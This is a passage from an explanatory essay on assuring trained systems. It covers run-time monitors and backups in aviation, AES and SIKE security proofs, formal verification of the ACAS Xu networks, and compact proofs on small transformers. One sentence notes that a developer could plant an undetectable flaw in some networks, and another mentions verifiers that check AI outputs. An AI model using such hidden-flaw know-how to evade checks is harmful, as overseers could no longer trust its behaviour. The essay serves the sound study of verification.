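As a rough example, five bands of height, four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and ten types of runway make 600 combinations. If a developer tests 3,000 random images in each, 1.8 million labelled images in all, and finds no errors, it can claim an error rate below one in a thousand for any given combination. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so that rate still allows up to 36 errors in an hour of flight. Successive images also look alike, so errors may occur in several images in a row. Proof can sometimes establish more than sampling, as it has for some of the behaviour of ACAS Xu, a small trained collision-avoidance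 network.

Regulators could describe the goals of learning assurance well before they had agreed on methods for meeting them. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on ED-324/ARP6983, an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. As the committee's first step, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed whether the existing standards were compatible with machine learning. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance, and has published the final report.

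### A monitor and a backup

A system can be complicated inside and still fail in only a few ways. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Engineers can therefore build protection around a trained component without explaining how it works.

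In run-time assurance, the trained component controls the aircraft while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a dangerous state. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. Developers verify the monitor and backup by conventional means.

Suppose a trained network flies a drone that must not cross a boundary, and a monitor can switch control to a backup that brakes. The drone's top speed is 20 metres per second, the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the switch takes half a second. The drone covers 10 metres during the switch and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. If the monitor switches to the backup at least 60 metres from the boundary, the drone cannot cross it, whatever the network does. The proof assumes that the speed and position readings are correct and that the brakes perform as stated. If a tailwind halves the braking, the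 drone needs 110 metres to stop, so a switch at 60 metres lets it overshoot the boundary by 50.

American F-16 fighters have had a system of this kind since 2014, though it takes over from a human pilot rather than a network. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out.

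If an airliner's network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup together may miss at most one such error in a million to keep the total at one per billion hours. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, so Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too. Fog that causes errors in the network may also cause the monitor to fail if both use the same camera. Because the monitor is software, measuring a miss rate of one in a million for it would take very long tests.

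Run-time assurance also needs a danger that a simple program can recognise and a safe action that is always available. A simple program can check the distance to a boundary, but it can't check from an image that no aircraft is ahead. Handing control to a surprised pilot isn't a verified backup, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Guaranteed Safe AI proposals apply a similar idea to AI systems in general, by checking their outputs with a designed verifier.

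### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Bailey's (2025) *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* reported that the agency wanted to leave room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that, as of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses, and that a second proposal applying the standards to particular areas of aviation was still to come. A concept paper that EASA released in June extends the work to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

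As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish ED-324/ARP6983 in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE schedule had supporting guidance and an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning coming as late as mid-2027.

Regulators can approve a single product before general rules exist by setting special conditions for it. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. EASA would continue to assess the system's safety in service. No approval appears to have been announced by early October 2026.

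## The AES and SIKE ciphers: what design proofs covered and what they did not

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Random testing falls short for flight software and is even less useful for ciphers, because an attacker picks the inputs most likely to expose a weakness. Cryptographers have proofs about many ciphers, but the proofs have limits. AES, the most widely used cipher, has a proof against one way of using two known attacks. SIKE, a newer scheme, had a proof that depended on an unproved assumption, and in 2022 two researchers broke the scheme on a single processor core.

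### How AES works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, in 2001, choosing a design by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The sender and receiver share a secret key. In the version with a 128-bit key, AES takes 16 bytes at a time (a byte is a number from 0 to 255), arranges them in a grid of four rows and four columns, and puts the grid through ten rounds. Each round has four steps:

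1. Replace every byte with another by looking it up in a fixed table, the S-box.
2. Shift the rows sideways, so that the four bytes of any column land in four different columns.
3. Mix the four bytes of each column together (the last round skips this step).
4. Combine the grid with numbers derived from the key.

A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. Trying them all at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. A cipher with a 128-bit key counts as broken, at least in theory, if anyone finds an attack that takes less work than trying every key.

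### The wide-trail argument

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and predicts how the difference will change from round to round. If a prediction comes true much more often than it would by chance, the attacker can use it to work out parts of the key. Only the S-box makes the outcome uncertain. The row shift and the column mixing change a difference in a completely predictable way, and the key doesn't affect it because both messages receive the same key numbers, which cancel out.

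An S-box is active if the two messages give it different bytes. Nasr and Carlini point out in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that, for any input difference to an active S-box and any output difference, at most 4 of the 256 possible input bytes produce that output difference. A prediction about one active S-box is therefore correct with probability at most 4/256, or 2<sup>−6</sup>. The attacker needs a trail, a prediction of the difference after every round, with as few active S-boxes as possible. Daemen and Rijmen (2001) proved in *The Wide Trail Design Strategy* that every trail has many.

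They first proved that any two rounds contain at least 5 active S-boxes. If any byte in a column differs, the number of differing bytes before the mixing step plus the number after it is at least 5. For example, one differing byte always becomes four, and two become at least three. Each differing byte before the mixing step came out of an active S-box in the same round, and each one after it enters an active S-box in the next round.

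The four-round proof counts columns. Each column that contains a difference when round 1 mixes it accounts for at least 5 active S-boxes in rounds 1 and 2, and each such column in round 3 accounts for at least 5 in rounds 3 and 4. A column that contains a difference when round 2 mixes it has *p* differing bytes before the mixing and *q* after it, where *p* + *q* is at least 5. Round 2's row shift gathered the *p* bytes from *p* different columns, all of which round 1 had mixed. Round 3's row shift moves the *q* bytes into *q* different columns, which round 3 then mixes. Rounds 1 and 3 therefore mix at least 5 columns that contain a difference, which gives at least 25 active S-boxes over the four rounds.

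A four-round trail therefore has a probability of at most (2<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>25</sup> = 2<sup>−150</sup>. Only 2<sup>127</sup> pairs of 16-byte messages have any given difference, so even an attacker who encrypted all of them would have about a one in eight million chance of seeing any pair follow the trail. The full cipher has six more rounds. Linear cryptanalysis, the other standard attack, relies on combinations of input and output bits that agree slightly more or less than half the time, and the count of 25 limits it in the same way.

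### Where the proof stops

The bound applies to one trail at a time, while an attacker cares only about the differences at the start and end. Many trails can connect the same two differences, and their probabilities add up. If 2<sup>30</sup> trails, each with probability 2<sup>−150</sup>, did so, the total would be 2<sup>−120</sup>, and an attacker could expect 128 pairs with the right difference at the end. Daemen and Rijmen argued that such clustering would depend so heavily on the key that nobody could find it in practice. But cryptographers had already seen trails cluster in some other ciphers, and in 2001 the two designers left open whether clustering weakened theirs. They called limiting the trails a sound design strategy but added that "it doesn't result in a proof of security". Multiplying the rounds' probabilities to get a trail's probability also assumes that the rounds behave as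 if they were independent.

Other attacks don't depend on finding a likely trail. The best ones on shortened versions of AES use the fact that four rounds, observed at a single byte, can produce only a tiny fraction of the patterns that a random process could. In July 2026, Nasr and Carlini, who work at Anthropic, improved one of these attacks by using the simple algebraic formula behind the S-box. The designers had chosen that same formula partly because it gives provably strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis.

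The proof covers the mathematics but not the software that implements it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

### Twenty-five years of attacks

Most of the confidence in AES comes from public attempts to break it. Anyone can read the design, and a cryptographer who found a serious flaw would become famous. *Revisiting the Biclique Attack on the AES*, by de Carvalho and Kowada, lists the best results against all ten rounds of the 128-bit version. They all use an elaborate method of testing every key while reusing parts of the calculation. Nasr and Carlini give the best results for seven rounds.

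| Rounds attacked | Encrypted blocks the attacker needs | Work, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10, trying every key | 1 or 2 | 2<sup>128</sup> |
| 10 | 1 | 2<sup>126.69</sup> |
| 10 | 2<sup>88</sup> | 2<sup>125.90</sup> |
| 10 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>125.64</sup> |
| 7 (2013) | 2<sup>105</sup> | 2<sup>99</sup> |
| 7 (2026) | 2<sup>105</sup> | 2<sup>89.3</sup> to 2<sup>91.4</sup> |

The fastest attack on the full cipher is about five times faster than trying every key, which would cut the ten trillion years to two trillion. The attacker also needs every possible block encrypted under the key, and someone with that collection could read any message without the key. De Carvalho and Kowada matched this speed but could not beat it, and no later attack on the full cipher seems to have beaten it.

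Cryptographers test AES by attacking versions with fewer rounds. According to Sun, List and Zhang (2026), the best key-recovery attack still reaches only seven rounds, so the last three serve as a safety margin. The 2026 attack reduced the computation needed to break seven rounds by a factor of several hundred, though it is still infeasible. Claude found the idea in about a week, with a few prompts from a researcher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Because nobody can run the 2<sup>89</sup> steps the attack requires, they proved parts of the argument by computer and ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) suggests that the more significant result may be that Claude found nothing stronger. That is a reasonable view, although one company's experiments add little to the evidence from 25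 years of failed attacks.

### Security reductions as conditional guarantees

AES requires both sides to share a key already. Strangers on the internet don't, so they need public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key and only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that designers make ciphers like AES deliberately messy, but a public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo without the private key. People have found only a handful of such operations.

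Cryptographers cannot prove that undoing these operations is hard. They can often prove a reduction, which shows that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve some well-known problem. In a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the owner picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, *n*. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone with a machine that can undo this step can also factor *n*. Suppose *n* is 77. They choose 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and use the machine to find a number whose square leaves 23. There are four such numbers: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the machine returns 45, they subtract 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. The machine receives only the remainder, so its answer can't depend on which of the four numbers they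 chose. The method therefore works about half the time, and they can repeat it with a new number if it fails.

If factoring large numbers is hard, decrypting Rabin's messages without the primes is hard too. The proof of this is complete, but factoring might turn out to be easy. The proof also covers only an attacker who works without the owner's help. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt chosen messages can use the results to find the primes by following the steps of the proof.

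### SIKE

In 2016 NIST began a competition to replace the public-key schemes that a large quantum computer could break. One entry, SIKE, grew out of SIDH, a key-exchange protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Each party chooses a secret map, called an isogeny, from a public starting curve to another curve, and publishes the second curve. The curves and maps are of a special kind, and nobody knew an efficient way to find the map from the two curves. For the smallest version of SIKE, the best general attack needed roughly 2<sup>108</sup> steps.

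The two parties must also arrive at the same key, so each publishes where their secret map sends certain points. SIKE's security therefore depended on a slightly different problem, finding the map while also knowing where it sends those points. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* calls this problem SSI-T.

NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its process on 5 July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it with the attack described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the attack, running on one processor core, broke the smallest proposed version in under an hour and the strongest in about 20 hours. It also solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in less than five minutes.

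Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani. An attacker guesses a small piece of the secret, uses the published points to glue two curves into a more complicated surface, and checks whether the surface later splits back into two curves. By Kani's theorem it does so when the guess is right, and a wrong guess almost never passes. This lets the attacker find the secret piece by piece. In the smallest version of SIKE, one party's secret is about 137 digits long in base three, so there are 3<sup>137</sup> possibilities, but checking each digit separately takes only a few hundred guesses. The attack would not work without the published points, and finding a map between two curves from the curves alone is still hard as far as anyone knows.

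The reduction correctly showed that SIKE would be secure if SSI-T were hard. When SIKE was broken, SIDH had been public for 11 years and Kani's theorem for 25, but few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them. The length of time a scheme has been public is therefore a poor measure of how well it has been examined, unless the right specialists have studied it.

AI models may now supply some of the missing scrutiny. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review for NIST when Claude, working with an Anthropic researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack but had not settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK, and Claude found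 it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two schemes that NIST standardised in 2024. The attack is impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), but it reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in the family of problems both schemes depend on. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported that a group of cryptographers recommended combining schemes built on different mathematics, so that one broken assumption would not expose everything. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that only attempts to break cryptography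 with the best available tools would make people trust it more.

### How trained networks differ

Daemen and Rijmen chose a structure for AES that made their proof possible. One encryption with a 128-bit key passes 160 bytes through the same S-box, and an argument of a few paragraphs covers every trail through four rounds. Ordinary training does not favour weights that are easy to reason about, and a large language model's weights may all be different.

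Ciphers also have a short, exact goal, which is that no attacker can recover the key with less work than trying every possibility. When an attack is practical to run, like those on SIKE, anyone can check that it works by running the code. There is no such test for whether a network does what its makers intend, and a network can meet an exact but narrower goal, such as the courier's cost limit, and still misbehave.

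The third advantage is time. NIST publishes its candidates and waits years for people to attack them, which is how SIKE and HAWK were broken before becoming standards. AI companies pay outsiders to attack their models, but they often replace a model within months, and a failed attack on one set of weights is only weak evidence that the next set is secure. In some kinds of network, a dishonest developer could also plant a flaw that no efficient search would find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

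AES shows that people can reasonably rely on a system without a full proof that it is safe. Requiring a complete proof of a trained network's behaviour before using it would set a higher standard than AES meets. Failed attacks on AES are strong evidence of its security because cryptographers agree on what a successful attack would look like. For an AI system with open-ended tasks, developers would first have to define failure precisely enough for outsiders to search for it.

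## ACAS Xu: proofs about a trained collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells a drone whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Engineers built an early prototype from small neural networks, which have become a standard test case for formal verification. Since 2017, researchers have proved that the networks follow certain rules for every input in a stated range, which sampling cannot establish. They have also shown that the same networks can steer a drone into a collision.

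### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Engineers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. So they trained networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

The prototype described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

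Each network has 300 units, arranged in six layers between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 weights. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, which could still give bad advice on inputs between those tested.

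### Ten rules

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for the networks and built a program, Reluplex, to check them. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a rule. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule.

Rule 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone. It applies when the drone is flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. In every such case, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, so it must advise a turn.

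| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Hours for finished checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Held on all | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead and flying away: advise a turn | 42 | Held on all | 3 |
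| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 6 |

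Of the 171 checks, Reluplex proved the rule in 130, found an input that broke it in 36 and ran out of time in five. Two rules failed. For rule 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. For rule 2, the rule itself was wrong, and the engineers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away.

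The researchers also checked local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input never change the advisory. For one input, they proved in about ten minutes that no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs would alter the advisory. When they allowed changes of up to 0.05, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find one that did.

### Proof by cases

A network with two units is enough to show how such a proof works. It computes

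y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which is the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the rule is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method works out a range for each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y is at most 1 + 1 = 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the rule, because the method treats the two units as if both could reach 1 at once. The checker in the courier example similarly bounded two terms separately and rejected a good model.

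Splitting at x = 0 fixes the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the rule holds.

Once every unit is known to be either on (its input is positive) or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. A computer can then check the rule quickly with linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. But each unit doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 units there could be 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to check one by one.

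Reluplex avoids most of them. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies as it searches for a solution. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after five repairs have failed. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, many of which then turn out to be always on or always off. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about a tenth of the units. Even so, checking rule 1 took 1.5 million splits.

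### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, you must choose true or false for each of many variables so that every clause in a list is true. A clause might be "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. A single ReLU unit can then test the clause:

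clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

If A and B are 0 and C is 1, the inner sum is 0, the ReLU gives 1, and the clause is 0, or false. If at least one part is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0, and the clause is 1. A final unit adds up the clauses. With 100 clauses, the output can reach 100 only if some choice of values makes them all true. A method that could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Since a network's inputs can also fall between 0 and 1, the proof adds units that rule out values not very close to either.

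Researchers have since built a broader impossibility argument about AI safety on this hardness result. The theorem is about the worst case, so particular networks can still be easy to check. It also has little to do with training, because a person designed the hard-to-check networks in the proof unit by unit.

### Bounding with lines

Most of the best current tools replace ranges with straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Applied to the two-unit network, this gives

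y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, and the rule follows without any splitting. Unlike the separate ranges, the lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so it can be used for a lower bound. With slopes of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. With equal slopes the x terms cancel again and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. Because a poor choice of slopes loosens the bound without making it false, a verifier can search for better ones with the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks.

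The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN (α,β-CROWN) pushes the lines through the whole network and adjusts their slopes. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up, so the bound may be too loose to prove the rule. The program then splits a unit into on and off cases, uses the extra information to tighten the bound in each, drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. Graphics processors handle many cases at once.

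### Training a network to be easy to check

Developers can also choose a training method that makes the proof easier. The courier model that subtracts 2 times the distance from 5 times the distance fits the records as well as one that multiplies the distance by 3. But calculating the range of each term separately gives the first model an upper limit of 250 euros, compared with 150 for the second. In certified training, the firm adds this calculated limit to the error that gradient descent reduces, which moves training towards the simpler model.

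Soares and Yudkowsky warn that different mechanisms can fit the same training data. Certified training favours those that people can check, although only against rules they can write down.

The method reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks get well over 90 per cent right when sorting small photographs into ten categories. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one network trained this way got 83.5 per cent right. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best figures were 57.7 per cent right and 35.5 per cent proved.

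A wider version of the first network classified more photographs correctly (85.4 per cent), but alpha-beta-CROWN could verify only 60.3 per cent. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on 14.3 per cent of photographs, up from 6.6 per cent for the first network.

### The verification contest

Verification researchers compare their tools every year in a contest called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven took part in 2026. A tool earns 10 points for proving a rule or finding an input that breaks it, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

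In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. The time limit was 116 seconds per check, whereas some of the original checks had taken days. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the contest and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Weights in each | Inputs that vary | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
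| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generating road images and estimating distance from them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sorting photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

A network with more weights is not always harder to check. The road-image networks are by far the largest in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, and the tool settled nearly every check. In the photograph checks, every colour value can change. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed these checks, had also removed the photographs that a simple method could verify, so the tool would succeed on a larger share of ordinary photographs than 160 of 200.

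Vibecheck came second with 3,108 checks settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a trained AI system wrote most of the verifier. The contest recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. For most checks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds an input that breaks the rule. They hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

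Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, are harder to verify because their units combine inputs in more complicated ways. The 2026 contest included two transformers that classify images. The alpha-beta-CROWN team deliberately made them small, with two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and replaced one standard component. They classify only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. Companies rarely publish the size of their current leading models, but GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than two million times as many as either of these transformers. The contest's largest network, an older image classifier with 138 million weights, is still more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, and some of the checks on it allow only a single pixel to change.

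### Rounding errors

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that a network's output therefore depends on the number format and the order of the additions, so a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the one in use.

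People can exploit a verifier's rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes an efficient search that found inputs proving a verifier wrong about a trained network it had declared robust. The verifier was complete and supposed to be sound, but it modelled rounding inaccurately. Reluplex has the same weakness. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

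The obvious remedy is to verify the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests this approach on 912 pieces of network code. The tools that check real code don't scale well to large networks, so engineers often fall back on idealised models or ordinary testing. One function used in the code never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic.

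Rounding matters most when a rule only just holds. In earlier contests, one tool could prove a rule while another found a counterexample that broke it by a tiny amount, and the judges could accept both answers. The 2026 contest rules accept a counterexample only if it breaks the rule, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network on a fixed set-up. Engineers can also leave a margin by proving a slightly stricter rule than they need, but they still have to know how large the rounding errors can get.

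### Unsafe in flight

Each of the ten rules concerns one answer from one network. In flight, the drone gets a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the situation for the next one. Rule 3 shows how much this matters, because it covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. They meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the drone less than 30 feet sideways. Reluplex proved that the network always advises a turn in this situation, but the turn would come too late to prevent the collision.

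Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the drone never comes within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, turns that begin immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and, for each, calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to see which of these positions would have produced advisories that led to the collision. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were beyond the system's range of about 10 nautical miles. To make the number of positions finite, they rounded the distances, speeds and headings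 before giving them to the networks. Because the method only runs the networks, it works for a network of any size. However, the network must have few inputs, since each additional input multiplies the number of combinations to check.

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, a fast intruder was catching up from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path. The system then commanded a turn that took the drone back in front of the intruder.

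At least some of the fault may lie in the parts that people designed. In another collision, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get away. A longer range might have prevented that collision. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump, which results from how the engineers chose to represent direction, caused the error.

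The researchers proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in about half an hour. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks.

Simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of random encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number engineers had used to assess the system. A batch averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07 when they were climbing or descending towards each other, so most of those batches had none.

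### Where people can write the rule

For ACAS Xu, engineers can at least say exactly what the system must prevent, and they had a table to compare the networks with. Language is much harder. One group of checks in VNN-COMP concerns chatbots, which European law requires to disclose that they aren't human. The researchers took sentences in which users ask whether they're talking to a human and generated rewordings of each. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained the lists for a sentence and its rewordings. The verifier tried to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 weights, classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

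These proofs were possible even though nobody designed the ACAS Xu weights, because bounding and splitting work the same way however the weights were chosen. Size is an obstacle, although designers have an advantage here because they can choose a structure that makes a proof short, as Daemen and Rijmen did for AES. Certified training achieves something similar for a trained network but reduces its accuracy. Faster verifiers won't solve the separate problem of lacking a specification. Engineers can define a near-collision as two aircraft within 500 feet at the same altitude, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer from a chatbot.

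## Max-of-K transformers: proofs built on reverse-engineered networks

The ACAS Xu verifiers split a network's units into on and off cases without needing to know what the units do. Another approach is to work out how a trained network does its task, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and use that knowledge to write a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very simple transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Understanding the networks better let them write shorter proofs, but the shortest proofs guaranteed much less.

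### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They called the task Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the network is given. On average, the networks were correct on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

Each network works in two main steps. The first, called attention, gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. For the input 50, 49, 12, 20, the network gives about 77 per cent of the weight to 50, 23 per cent to 49 and almost nothing to the others. The second step copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. This gives 50 the highest score, so the network outputs 50.

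The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. The network also has a direct path that carries the last number to the output without attention, and the order of the numbers affects the attention weights, but both effects are small. Deleting the part of attention that depends on order hardly changed the average accuracy.

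### Shortening the proof

With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 inputs. The simplest proof, brute force, runs the network on all of them and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy. Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that this takes about a minute and a half. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. For 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would need about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, 2<sup>70</sup> times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

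Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs consist of a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument, on paper, that the program's answer is correct for any weights. The researchers could therefore apply the same proof to all 151 networks. If they had misunderstood a network, the program would give a lower but still valid minimum. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

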